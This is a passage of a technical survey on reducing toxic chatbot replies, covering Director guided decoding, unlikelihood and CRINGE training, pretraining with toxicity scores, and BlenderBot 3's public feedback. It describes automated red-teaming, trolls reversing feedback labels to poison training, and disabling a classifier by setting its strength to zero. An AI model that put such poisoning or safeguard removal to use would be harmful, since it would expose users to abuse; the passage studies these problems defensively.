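P(v) = P_LM(v) · P_class(v)^γ / Z

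where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and γ sets the strength of the classifier. At γ = 1 this is Bayes' rule. Suppose a user has just insulted the chatbot, and only three tokens could begin its reply.

| First token | P_LM | P_class | Result, γ = 0.5 | Result, γ = 1 | Result, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.0000009 |
| "Sorry" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
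| "Why" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The column for γ = 1 comes from multiplying 0.6 by 0.05, 0.3 by 0.9 and 0.1 by 0.8, which gives 0.03, 0.27 and 0.08, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.38. At γ = 5, the value used in the safety experiments, the suspicious token's probability falls almost to zero. But the exponent also distorts the choice between the two harmless tokens. "Sorry" was three times as likely as "Why" and is now more than five times as likely, although the classifier gives both high scores.

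The same rule can prevent contradictions if the labels mark contradictions instead of abuse. In an example from Arora and colleagues, a reply begins "I like sports, but dislike". The language-model head gives "sports" a probability of 0.25 and "the" 0.2, while the classifier head gives them 0.05 and 0.99. Multiplying the two values for each word makes "the" about 16 times as probable as "sports".

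At each position in a labelled reply, only the output for the token that actually appears there receives a label, so the thousands of other sigmoid outputs can drift. Arora and colleagues tried adding a squared-error regulariser that pulls the unlabelled outputs towards a neutral 0.5. At γ = 5, however, a token rated 0.9 still gets 19 times the classifier weight of one rated 0.5. This could favour the stock phrases of polite conversation over rarer words, though nobody seems to have tested that.

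### Fewer toxic replies

For the safety experiments, Arora and colleagues started from a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot model trained on Reddit but not fine-tuned on polite conversation. They trained the classifier head on labelled Wikipedia comments, BAD and older collections of offensive messages. In the test, the model replied to toxic Wikipedia comments that were not in the training set, and a safety classifier judged the replies. The reported "classifier accuracy" is essentially the share of replies that passed. They measured generation F1 on friendly ConvAI2 conversations.

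| Method | Passed, 400M model | Generation F1, 400M | Seconds per reply, 400M | Passed, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.607 | 0.159 | 0.228 | 0.561 |
| Re-ranking | 0.746 | 0.153 | 0.247 | 0.666 |
| FUDGE | 0.628 | 0.154 | 1.988 | 0.598 |
| PACER | 0.731 | 0.155 | 3.726 | 0.714 |
| Director | 0.903 | 0.156 | 0.316 | 0.862 |
| Director, regulariser | 0.933 | 0.158 | 0.286 | not reported |
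| Director, frozen | 0.775 | 0.157 | 0.523 | not reported |

Director cuts the share of failed replies from 39% to 10%, or to 7% with the regulariser, and barely changes F1. The gain is similar for the 3-billion-parameter model, even though Arora and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for the smaller model. The larger baseline is slightly more toxic than the smaller one.

The timings support the main claim about speed but are too noisy for finer comparisons. The frozen version of Director took 65% longer than the normal version, although both do exactly the same computation per token. FUDGE and PACER were slower by factors of 9 and 16, and they also keep a second model with 300 million parameters in memory. PACER was designed to be faster than FUDGE but was slower here, probably because Arora and colleagues ran it at far more than 5% of the positions.

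The comparison also favors Director by omitting GeDi, which had already scored the whole vocabulary and took about 1.6 times as long as the unguided model. As the Director paper describes it, FUDGE multiplies the language model's probability by the classifier's probability once, and only for the ten most likely tokens, while Director raised the classifier's probability to the fifth power and applied it to every token. The worked example shows how much the exponent matters, so a higher exponent might have improved FUDGE's results. Yang and Klein had mentioned that option but rejected it because it departs from Bayes' rule.

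Re-ranking could also have been a stronger baseline. It had to choose among beam-search candidates, which are often rewordings of one another, as Nie and colleagues had found with contradictions. If 61% of independently sampled replies would pass, the chatbot needs fewer than two attempts on average to find one. Guidance is worth more on prompts to which nearly every reply is toxic, which the average obscures, but a test with independent samples would have shown how much more. The comparison also omitted a two-stage model with a stock reply.

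### Who judged the replies

Arora and colleagues call the evaluation classifier independent, but according to their appendix, it was trained on the same safety datasets as Director's classifier head and was also used for re-ranking. Re-ranking therefore lost even though the same classifier selected and scored its replies, which makes Director's lead over it more convincing. But Director and the evaluation classifier are likely to miss some of the same unsafe replies, which are then counted as safe.

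People judged 150 randomly chosen pairs of replies, each with one from Director and one from the baseline. They found 107 of Director's replies safe (71%) and 54 of the baseline's (36%). The margins of error are 7 to 8 points, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. They preferred Director's reply in 67 pairs and the baseline's in 17, and called the other 66 ties.

Human raters judged far fewer replies safe than the classifier did, for both models. They found a similar improvement, 35 points compared with the classifier's 30, so the classifier seems to have overestimated safety by a roughly similar amount for both. Still, 43 of Director's 150 replies were not judged safe. On Xu and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, the ordinary BlenderBot had scored 68% and the two-stage models about 98%. The raters, comments and models differed, but this rough comparison suggests that Director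 made a rude Reddit model about as safe as fine-tuning on polite conversation does, and left it much less safe than the two-stage models.

The hostility in the Wikipedia comments is also easy to handle, because the commenters were abusing other editors and could not adjust to a chatbot's answers the way the BAD workers could. Arora and colleagues trained Director on BAD conversations but didn't test it on any.

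Director's training was poorly suited to preventing agreement with harmful remarks. Most of the safety data consisted of single messages with no context. The encoder needed a context, so Arora and colleagues used the message itself, and the model learned from exchanges in which someone appears to repeat the previous speaker word for word. This worked best on the validation set of the options they tried. It teaches the classifier head which words are abusive, but only the multi-turn conversations in the data could teach it which harmless words become a problem after a particular remark.

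In the published examples, the baseline swears back when told to go away in obscene terms, while Director apologises and says that it was just trying to help. When a comment calls a named editor a vandal and a troll, Director thanks the writer and promises to check. When another user announces that they will stop editing and that an administrator doesn't deserve the post, Director thanks them for an offer they never made and declines it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the replies can be more generic or less on topic, and suggest that this might be a good strategy with hostile users. Generation F1 can't measure this problem because it is calculated on friendly conversations.

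### Fewer contradictions, or fewer claims

To reduce contradictions, Director fine-tuned the 400-million-parameter model on BlenderBot's paid conversations and trained the classifier head on DECODE, a collection of deliberate contradictions, with γ set to 1.

| Method | Passed | Generation F1 | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.770 | 0.171 | 0.195 |
| Re-ranking | 0.870 | 0.171 | 0.203 |
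| FUDGE | 0.880 | 0.163 | 7.347 |
| PACER | 0.915 | 0.177 | 7.561 |
| Director | 0.921 | 0.171 | 0.190 |
| Director, regulariser | 0.942 | 0.173 | 0.238 |
| Director, frozen | 0.914 | 0.166 | 0.238 |

All the methods help, and Director leads PACER by only 0.6 points. Its lead was about seven points (97% against 90%) on the validation set, but Arora and colleagues used that set to choose the best version of each method, so most of that lead probably came from the selection. Director's clear advantage is speed, as it runs about 40 times as fast as PACER.

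The only measure of contradiction was a classifier trained on DECODE, which is weak evidence because Nie and colleagues' detector had missed most of the contradictions that people found in re-ranked replies. Three of the four published examples also suggest how Director improves its score. In one, both models are asked when they last made an omelette. The baseline says that it has no time for breakfast, though it has just discussed its breakfasts. Director says "Yes, it was delicious!", asks what the user does for a living, and answers its own question by saying that it is a chef. In two other examples, Director's reply ends with a question, which none of the baseline's replies do. Four hand-picked conversations can't establish a pattern, but a chatbot that asks more questions and makes fewer claims would contradict itself less often and so get a better score from the classifier.

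Director competed with the unlikelihood loss only on repetition. The labels came from a program that marked repeated word sequences in GPT-2's own output. On a combined measure of repetition, where lower is better, plain GPT-2 scored 74.8, the token-level unlikelihood loss 32.1 and Director 20.5 in its best version. A sequence-level unlikelihood loss, which penalises repeats in text that the model generates during training, did better still with 16.3. A simple decoding rule against repeated three-token sequences scored 21.0, practically the same as Director. In the safety experiments, where it would have been most useful to know whether an extra head beats a penalty on the ordinary one, there was no unlikelihood baseline. (Researchers at Meta later tested both on the same safety task.)

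### Switching the classifier off

At γ = 0, the factor P_class^γ equals 1 for every token, so the language-model head alone determines the reply. An adjustable γ is convenient for research and lets a developer tune the trade-off between safety and quality without retraining. Arora and colleagues found that quality fell steadily as they raised γ. However, anyone who downloads the model can remove its protection by setting γ to 0, which is even easier than deleting the classifier from a two-stage model.

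With joint training, setting γ = 0 doesn't exactly restore the original chatbot, because training the classifier head also changed the shared transformer. In some experiments this slightly raised the language-model head's perplexity. The frozen version in the tables trains only the new head, so γ = 0 restores the original model exactly. But it passed the safety test only 77.5% of the time, against 90.3% for joint training. Likelihood training apparently doesn't leave enough information about toxicity in the final vector for one extra layer to use. On contradictions, freezing lowered the score by less than a point.

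All of these methods can steer a model towards toxic text as well as away from it. Dathathri and colleagues and Yang and Klein both warn of this risk.

### Guided decoding in 2025 and 2026

Guided decoding has since spread well beyond toxicity. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists a monitor that analyses program code while a model writes it, and a method that compares text with a picture to discourage descriptions of things the picture doesn't show. *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (2026) applies FUDGE's rule, with an adjustable strength, to planning how to make chemicals. As with earlier methods, it is difficult for the classifier to estimate a property of a complete reaction from the part written so far.

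Among the safety methods, one for question answering is particularly close to Director. *Memory-Augmented Knowledge Fusion with Safety-Aware Decoding for Domain-Adaptive Question Answering* (2025) uses sigmoid outputs that operate on the language model's own activations. One checks the context before the answer begins, and another checks each step. The token scores o then change to

õ = o − λ (s₀ + sₜ) m

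where s₀ and sₜ are 1 if the respective check exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise, λ is the strength, and m is a learned list of how much to lower each token. Unlike Director, this leaves the model alone as long as neither check fires. But m is the same in every conversation, so the method lowers the same tokens after a threat as after a dangerous medical question. Director's classifier head can give a token a different rating each time.

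*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) addresses the distortion that a large exponent causes among harmless tokens. A small classifier on the model's activations estimates whether the finished output will be safe. The decoder draws up to K tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and accepts the first whose estimate reaches a threshold. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.5, "Sorry" and "Why" would both pass and keep their three-to-one ratio.

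If none of the K draws passes, the decoder takes the best of them, even if it is bad. With "You" at a probability of 0.6 and K = 5, all five draws would be "You" about 8% of the time, and the chatbot would then say it. Director at γ = 5 would almost never say it. A larger K reduces the risk but takes more computation.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) checks a reply after each completed claim instead of at every token. A separate guardrail model sorts the text into categories such as "violence" or "safe", and depending on the category, the decoder may go back to the end of the previous claim and write the passage again. The guardrail doesn't have to classify an unfinished phrase such as "You are", and it can be a large model because it runs only once per claim. This is in effect a two-stage model that screens a reply in pieces and rewrites a rejected passage instead of changing the subject.

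*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) fixes only the first few tokens of the reply and lets the model generate the rest. It counts both successful attacks and over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a guardrail wrongly blocks, as failures. The *DIRECTOR* experiments did not measure over-refusal. Their harmless test was small talk about hobbies and pets, so they could not show whether the classifier would also suppress a sensible answer to someone who quotes an insult and asks what to do about it.

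## Unlikelihood on replies flagged as unsafe, 2022 to 2023

The unlikelihood loss looks like an obvious remedy for offensive replies, since collections such as BAD contain many negative examples, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues had tried it on unsafe replies. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), three of whom had also worked on Director, tested it on them at Meta in *The CRINGE Loss*.

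### Training on flagged replies

The method needs conversations in which people or a safety classifier have marked replies as safe or unsafe. Each unsafe reply, with its context, is a negative example, and safe replies or ordinary dialogue are the positive examples. Training minimises the likelihood loss on the positive examples plus α times the unlikelihood loss on every token of the unsafe replies. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* did the same with contradictions.

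Suppose a flagged reply is "you are an idiot", and the model gives its words probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. With α at 1, the penalty lowers the score of "are" by 0.5 and that of "idiot" by only 0.02. If a safe reply to a similar message also begins "you are", training on it raises the score of "are" by 0.5, so the two steps roughly cancel. No safe reply raises the score of "idiot", so the insult eventually becomes unlikely, but slowly.

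The larger α is, the more safe replies it takes to undo the penalty on harmless words. With α at 5, the flagged reply would push "are" down by 2.5, and five safe replies would be needed to restore it. If α is very small, the penalty has little effect. Researchers therefore try several values and compare the resulting models on validation data. Adolphs and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, each with a range of learning rates.

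Adolphs and colleagues trained for at most 20,000 steps of 16 examples each and lowered the learning rate whenever progress stalled. They compared the models on both safety and generation F1.

### Comparison with re-ranking and Director

Adolphs and colleagues reused Arora and colleagues' tests of safety and contradiction, with the same 400-million-parameter BlenderBot model and the same classifiers to score replies. They also scored safety with Perspective API.

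The paper proposes a loss called CRINGE, which contrasts each token of a negative example with a token sampled from the model's five most probable alternatives and trains the model to score the alternative higher. In the two-round version, the model also writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and training starts again with these replies added.

| Method | Safe replies | Safe replies, Perspective API | F1, safety models | Consistent replies | F1, contradiction models |
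|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.4% | 77.2% | 0.159 | 79.3% | 0.180 |
| Re-ranking | 74.6% | not tested | 0.153 | 87.0% | 0.171 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 0.165 | 92.3% | 0.180 |
| Sigmoid outputs only | 94.7% | 97.0% | 0.165 | 93.8% | 0.189 |
| Director | 95.2% | 100% | 0.164 | 94.7% | 0.174 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 0.165 | 95.3% | 0.184 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.166 | 96.5% | 0.184 |

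Unlikelihood training cut the share of unsafe replies from 40.6% to 13.3% without lowering F1. Re-ranking left 25.4% of replies unsafe, and Director left 4.8%. On contradictions, the unlikelihood model came within 2.4 points of Director and had a higher F1.

Director leads unlikelihood by anywhere from 4 to 9 points, depending on whose Director result is used. Arora and colleagues had reported 90.3% safe replies for Director on the same test, or 93.3% with their regulariser. The re-ranking row also comes from the Director paper, where the baselines were slightly different (60.7% and 77.0%). This difference matters little for safety, because unlikelihood leads re-ranking there by 12 points.

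The 99.9% for two-round CRINGE is less trustworthy than the other figures, because the classifier that judged the replies had also labelled the replies for the second round. Perspective API also detected almost no toxicity, which gives the result some support. But Adolphs and colleagues evaluated the replies only automatically, and in Arora and colleagues' earlier study, human raters judged just 71% of Director's replies safe. Adolphs and colleagues also didn't give the unlikelihood model a second round. Training on its own flagged replies might have helped it too, since the penalty is strongest on replies that the model is likely to give.

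The sigmoid model has a single output layer, like an ordinary chatbot, and uses the unlikelihood formula with a sigmoid in place of the softmax probability. It gave unsafe replies to only 5.3% of the comments, so the problem with unlikelihood training may be the softmax rather than the form of the penalty. With a softmax, the probability that one insult loses can go to tokens that begin other insults. This explanation isn't certain, because the sigmoid model also had an extra loss term for tokens that were neither positive nor negative examples.

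Adolphs and colleagues print replies from the unlikelihood model for the contradiction task but not for the safety task. In one conversation, both speakers have been wishing they could fly over the traffic. The baseline's reply is that it would be nice to take off and land without having to worry about traffic, and the unlikelihood model's is that it would be nice to take off and land at the same time. In another, a character who is in jail for stealing gum has to say what he did last time, and the unlikelihood model's reply uses a swear word and describes a beating from his father. This reply doesn't contradict anything in the conversation, and the penalty acts only on the fault that somebody has labelled.

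Unlikelihood did relatively well when the labels covered faults in general. In a third experiment, Adolphs and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot 2 on about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad. Unlikelihood raised F1 from 0.149 to 0.175, matching the best version of Director and scoring slightly below CRINGE (0.178). It also had the lowest perplexity of the methods for which they report one (9.1, compared with 10.0 for BlenderBot 2).

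### Safe examples without the penalty

The comparison lacks a model trained only on the positive examples. This matters because fine-tuning on cleaner conversation had already made the Reddit model much less offensive without any penalty. In *Click*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) included such a model when they tested several methods on BAD, whose provocative contexts are harder than Wikipedia comments.

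The starting model was a 365-million-parameter BlenderBot, and 25 replies were drawn for each context. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, according to a classifier trained on BAD. Perplexity was computed with a larger BlenderBot, and lower values mean more fluent replies. The last column is the share of word pairs that are distinct, a measure of variety.

| Method | Contexts with a toxic reply | Perplexity of replies | Distinct word pairs |
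|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies only | 45.0% | 5.23 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood | 45.3% | 6.32 | 0.42 |
| CRINGE | 43.7% | 9.06 | 0.42 |
| GeDi | 18.7% | 7.10 | 0.14 |
| Director | 16.4% | 7.93 | 0.26 |
| Click | 8.4% | 6.48 | 0.49 |

Here the unlikelihood penalty added nothing to training on the safe replies alone, and it made the replies somewhat less fluent. CRINGE hardly did better, though it had matched Director after a single round in the CRINGE paper. Director still worked, but its replies were much more repetitive.

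Zheng and colleagues' own method, Click, samples 20 replies to each context, labels them, and trains the model to prefer a safe reply to a toxic one that had been slightly more probable. It acts on the probability of the whole reply, so the model can lower that probability through whichever words matter. Human judges also found Click's replies less toxic than those from the other methods. Zheng and colleagues may have tuned unlikelihood and CRINGE less carefully than their own method, though they searched over settings for all of them.

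The contrast with Adolphs and colleagues' result may come from the way the two papers drew replies. Adolphs and colleagues used beam search and looked at one highly probable reply per comment. Zheng and colleagues sampled 25 times, which gives improbable replies many chances to appear. If every context were equally risky, a score of 45% would require only 2.4% of replies to be toxic:

1 − (1 − 0.024)²⁵ ≈ 0.45

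The unlikelihood penalty is weak on replies that a chatbot rarely produces. Training could remove the insults it uses most often and leave the rare ones almost untouched. A single reply from beam search would then look much safer, but 25 random samples would look nearly as bad as before. Neither paper tested this. The positive examples may also account for most of the gain in Adolphs and colleagues' experiment.

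### The penalty during pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the penalty from the first step of pretraining, so that the model would never learn to write insults in the first place. They used GPT-2's smallest design, with 124 million parameters, and trained it from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. These models continue text and are not chatbots. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, gave each sentence in the training data a probability of being toxic, and each method used these scores differently:

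- Ordinary training ignored the scores.
- Filtering discarded the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the remaining ones to reach the same number of tokens.
- Conditional training put a control token for "good" or "bad" before each sentence, and the model later wrote with the "good" token.
- Unlikelihood training used the ordinary loss on good sentences and the penalty on every token of bad ones, with α at 1.

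They also tried two methods from reinforcement learning that weight sentences by their scores. Both reduced toxicity only slightly and damaged the model's abilities.

To measure toxicity, they drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and scored them with Detoxify. They then tested the models with automated red-teaming, in which one language model writes prompts meant to draw harmful text from another. Over ten rounds, OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote new prompts modelled on those that had so far drawn the most toxic text, and the target model continued each prompt 512 times. To measure ability, they fine-tuned the models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. The dashes stand for values that the paper shows only in charts.

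| Training | Average toxicity, no prompt | Average toxicity, worst prompt found | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0141 | 0.96 | 72.1 |
| Filtering | – | – | 71.0 |
| Conditional | 0.0011 | 0.16 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | – | 0.008 | 68.8 |

Korbak and colleagues describe the unlikelihood model's reduction in unprompted toxicity as significant, but conditional training did best on that measure. Under attack, unlikelihood was the most robust method by a wide margin. Even after the worst prompt the attacker found, its text was less toxic on average than the ordinary model's text without any prompt. The result also held on a fixed set of difficult openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Still, no method was completely safe, and every model's average toxicity kept rising over the ten rounds, with no clear sign of levelling off.

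Unlikelihood training made the model more robust but considerably worse at general language tasks. Its accuracy was very low on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while conditional training slightly exceeded ordinary training. On GLUE, the unlikelihood model lost 3.3 points, about a sixth of the gain from pretraining, since a network with no pretraining scores 53.4. On judging whether a film review is positive or negative, it scored 81.9, which is closer to the 79.9 of the network without pretraining than to the ordinary model's 89.0. It lost just as much on rating how similar two sentences are, so the damage went beyond any failure to learn harsh language.

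Part of the damage may come from a very strict threshold, which the paper lists as 0.00078, apparently a probability of toxicity. Even the conditionally trained model's samples average 0.0011, above that threshold. The penalty must therefore have fallen on many sentences that no reader would call toxic, including all their ordinary words. Penalising those sentences teaches the model not to write normal English. Filtering used the same threshold but applied it to a whole document's average score, and its mistakes only deprive the model of examples.

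The success with toxicity did not carry over to the paper's other two tasks. When the penalty targeted personal information, such as names and email addresses, the model kept its abilities (its GLUE average was 72.9) but leaked only slightly less than the ordinary model. Unlikelihood was also the least robust method under attack. Korbak and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that insults draw on a fairly small vocabulary, so training penalises each word many times, whereas the range of names and addresses is unlimited. Shuster and colleagues had suspected something similar when the penalty failed to stop their chatbot from confusing its own character with its partner's. On the third task, avoiding violations of a code style guide, unlikelihood helped only slightly, and the model scored lowest of all on writing correct code.

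### Differences of method and of setting

Adolphs and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues both found that the unlikelihood penalty greatly reduces toxic output compared with ordinary training. Those are the only two methods that both groups tested, so their rankings don't conflict. None of these experiments compared Director with conditional training, or filtering with CRINGE.

The two studies do seem to disagree about whether the penalty harms a model's other abilities, since F1 rose slightly in one and general ability fell in the other. This is partly because they used different measures. Generation F1 on small talk about hobbies would probably not fall if a model became worse at reading long passages. The small rise in F1 also doesn't show that the penalty is harmless, because most of the other models that Adolphs and colleagues fine-tuned gained about as much, probably from the positive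 examples.

The settings also differ in ways that would make the damage worse in pretraining. Adolphs and colleagues started with a model that could already converse and trained it further on at most 320,000 examples. Most of their negative examples came from datasets labelled by people. Korbak and colleagues applied the penalty while their model was still learning the language, and took their labels from a classifier with a strict threshold.

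Pretraining probably also explains the exceptional robustness. A chatbot with ordinary pretraining has learned many rare insults, and a penalty that weakens as an insult becomes less probable has trouble removing them afterwards. A penalty applied from the start can suppress an insult before it becomes probable in any context. Korbak and colleagues found some evidence that timing matters when they took ordinary models that had finished 50% or 90% of pretraining and applied each method to the remaining tokens. None of these runs got toxicity as low as conditional training from the start, even though 10% of pretraining is far more training than developers usually do in fine-tuning. The benefit of starting early tended to be greater for methods that reduced toxicity more.

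The results of conditional training depend heavily on its details. Control tokens had barely helped the full BlenderBot or GPT-2, but Korbak and colleagues found that they worked substantially better with a label on every sentence than with one label for the whole document.

### Later tests

The closest thing to a replication is *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* by Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025). They took OLMo 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, shortly before the end of its pretraining and repeated the last 4 billion tokens, with about 5% of the text now coming from Reddit documents that had failed the original developers' toxicity filter. They compared four ways of using these documents: keeping only the harmless sentences, training on everything with the ordinary loss, applying the unlikelihood loss to the toxic sentences, and masking.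 Masking excludes the toxic sentences from the loss but leaves them in the context, so the model still has to read them to predict what follows.

Ordinary training on everything produced much more toxic text than the other methods. Unlikelihood and masking both made the model's internal activations better at distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones than ordinary training did, while training on the harmless sentences alone didn't help. Neither unlikelihood nor masking was better at both avoiding and recognising toxicity. But perplexity on harmless Reddit text was higher with unlikelihood (17.9) than with masking (17.1) or ordinary training on everything (17.4). Not rewarding the model for toxic sentences may therefore bring most of the benefit of penalising them, at least in a model whose earlier training data had been strictly filtered.

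Wang and colleagues' results also support the suspicion about Korbak and colleagues' threshold. Wang's group penalized only sentences that their classifier rated above 0.99, because penalizing possibly toxic ones as well made the model slightly worse. They attribute this to false alarms, which affect masking less.

Both methods kept their advantages after a short round of fine-tuning on 150,000 examples of instructions and answers. Current chatbots are far larger than the models tested and are also trained on people's preferences. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the comparison on such a chatbot. Research on reducing toxicity often still uses older models. For example, *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) fine-tunes GPT2-XL, OPT-6.7B, LLaMA2-7B and Falcon-7B, which date from 2019 to 2023.

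## BlenderBot 3 and learning from hostile users, 2022 to 2023

Most of the negative examples in the experiments described so far came from paid workers or automatic classifiers. Researchers at Meta also wanted examples from the public, because people who talk to a chatbot by choice bring up different subjects than paid testers do. On 5 August 2022 they announced a website where adults in the United States could talk to BlenderBot 3 and mark each reply as good or bad. In 2023 they used these conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x.

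### The public release

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that can search the internet and keep notes on what a user has told it. It comes in versions with 3, 30 and 175 billion parameters, and the largest is a fine-tuned copy of OPT-175B, Meta's general language model. Anyone could download the two smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the largest.

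BlenderBot 2 had relied on baked-in safety. For BlenderBot 3, Shuster and colleagues returned to the two-stage model because it had been safer in the 2020 comparison. They trained the safety classifier on BAD and other collections, and used a list of offensive words as a second check. Self-harm and medical subjects such as covid had their own checks and prepared messages. They also trained the chatbot on SaFeRDialogues, a collection of conversations in which one speaker objects to an offensive remark and the other responds graciously.

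The underlying model needed these layers. Shuster and colleagues say that even without them the 175-billion-parameter model is largely safer than the first BlenderBot, which is true for ordinary conversation but not for hostile messages. At least one of three automatic tools flagged 1.1% of its replies to safe messages, compared with 2.8% for the older model. After deliberately provocative messages, the figures were 27.8% for the new model and 16.1% for the older one. In a separate test with hateful statements, a safety classifier flagged 42.6% of the new model's replies and 6.5% of the first BlenderBot's. OPT-175B reached 69.8% on that test without fine-tuning, so BlenderBot 3 probably inherited the problem from it.

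According to Meta AI's announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users had to be over 18, acknowledge that the chatbot was for research and entertainment only and could make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. The chatbot still gave offensive replies. In a note added to the announcement on 8 August, Joelle Pineau, the head of Meta's fundamental AI research, called some of them painful to see but defended public demos as necessary for building robust chatbots.

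By then, users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 replies as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic. In a trial before the launch, users recruited through advertisements had flagged about 15 of the largest model's 9,197 replies (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate.

These figures are low partly because most people never press the button. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), paid workers read a sample of conversations from the first three and a half months. They judged 1.1% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate, about ten times the share that users flagged over the same period. All of these replies had passed the safety layers.

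### One button for helpers and trolls

A user who dislikes a reply can press a thumbs-down icon and pick a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude". A hostile user can press thumbs-down on a polite refusal and thumbs-up on an insult. Training then uses the refusal as a negative example and the insult as a positive one, which makes the chatbot more abusive, much as Tay's users made Tay more abusive by talking to it.

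Even when users are honest, a thumbs up or down carries less information than other kinds of feedback. In an experiment that Shuster and colleagues summarise, paid workers judged 33.2% of BlenderBot 2's replies good. Training the Director model on thumbs up and down raised this to 37.8%. Training on better replies that people had written raised it to 40.3%, and training on corrections to individual steps, such as the search query, raised it to 42.0%. Director trained on both the thumbs and the corrections reached 47.0%. Meta announced that BlenderBot 3 combined Director with an earlier search-based design, but according to the technical report, the released version used the corrections and not yet Director.

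Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for ways to keep the helpers' labels and discard the trolls'. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, each simulated user supplies about ten messages labelled safe or unsafe. The messages come from an earlier dataset, so the researchers know the correct labels. Half of the users are helpers, who label everything correctly, and half are trolls, who reverse 80% of their labels in the main test, so about 40% of all labels are wrong. A classifier with 128 million parameters trains on 200 of these messages and is tested on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

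The most successful filter works as follows:

1. Split the training messages into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on all the others.
2. Have that classifier predict the labels in the part it hasn't seen, and compare its predictions with the users' labels.
3. For each user, calculate the share of labels that differ from the predictions. If it exceeds a set limit, discard everything from that user.
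4. From the remaining users, discard only the messages whose labels differ from the predictions.
5. Train a new classifier on what is left, and use it to clean the validation data in the same way. Then train the final classifier on the cleaned data.

The first classifiers also learn from the trolls' labels, so the filter depends on most labels being right. If trolls supplied most of the labels, the filter would presumably discard the helpers instead.

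A softer version never bans a user outright. It scores each message by

s = α f + (1 − α) g

where f is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a user has labelled a message safe, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.4. If the user's other labels average 0.9 and α is 0.5, the score is 0.65. If they average 0.2, it is 0.3. With a limit of 0.5, the filter would keep the first user's label and discard the second's, although the message and the label are the same.

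The table gives the final classifier's error rate, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally. The last column is for what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who supply only abuse that is hard to recognise and label all of it safe.

| Filter | No trolls | Trolls reverse labels | Trolls label all safe | Trolls label all unsafe | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
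| Discard single messages | 5% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| Discard whole users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| Discard both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
| Perfect filter | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Combining the two kinds of removal cuts the error from 31% to 12%, and a perfect filter would cut it to 8%. The combination does little harm when there are no trolls. In the main test, the filter found 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it discarded were bad.

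Every filter in the table failed against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the training data contain no correctly labelled examples of the same kind of abuse, so the classifier cannot learn from them that the trolls' labels are wrong. They consider such users realistic and leave the problem open. The other simulated trolls may be easier to catch than real ones, because each has about ten labels and misleads at a steady rate. Someone who labels honestly for a while and lies only about one subject would be harder to detect.

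Ju and colleagues also tested the soft score on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. They identified poor-quality messages more accurately by considering the user's other messages than by judging each message alone. This supports the idea that trolls are repeat offenders, but the test concerned what users wrote, so it doesn't show that the filter can recognise a dishonest thumbs up.

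### What the public sent

Meta's full collection contains over 353,000 conversations, with 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. For their experiments, Xu and colleagues used the 227,637 conversations from before 18 November 2022. About 31% of users had given feedback.

Xu and colleagues used the website's safety classifier to separate out adversarial conversations. A conversation counted as adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. In a conversation of average length, about 23 messages, two flagged messages are enough. This put 60,128 conversations, or 26%, in the adversarial group. Xu and colleagues call the split relatively arbitrary, but paid workers judged 23.0% of users' messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 4.8% in the rest. For the chatbot's replies, the figures were 2.4% and 0.59%.

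The workers often disagreed with users' feedback. They rated as good 45.8% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate and 53.2% of those flagged as nonsensical. A thumbs up was more reliable but less informative, since workers approved of 89.7% of replies with a thumbs up but also 82.5% of replies without any feedback.

Trolls probably account for only a small part of this disagreement. Workers disputed 50.0% of the "inappropriate" flags in adversarial conversations, not much more than the 44.0% they disputed in standard ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that even users who are abusive to the chatbot may give much of their feedback in good faith. If so, a filter for trolls would miss the many false labels that come from sincere users whose judgement differs from the workers'.

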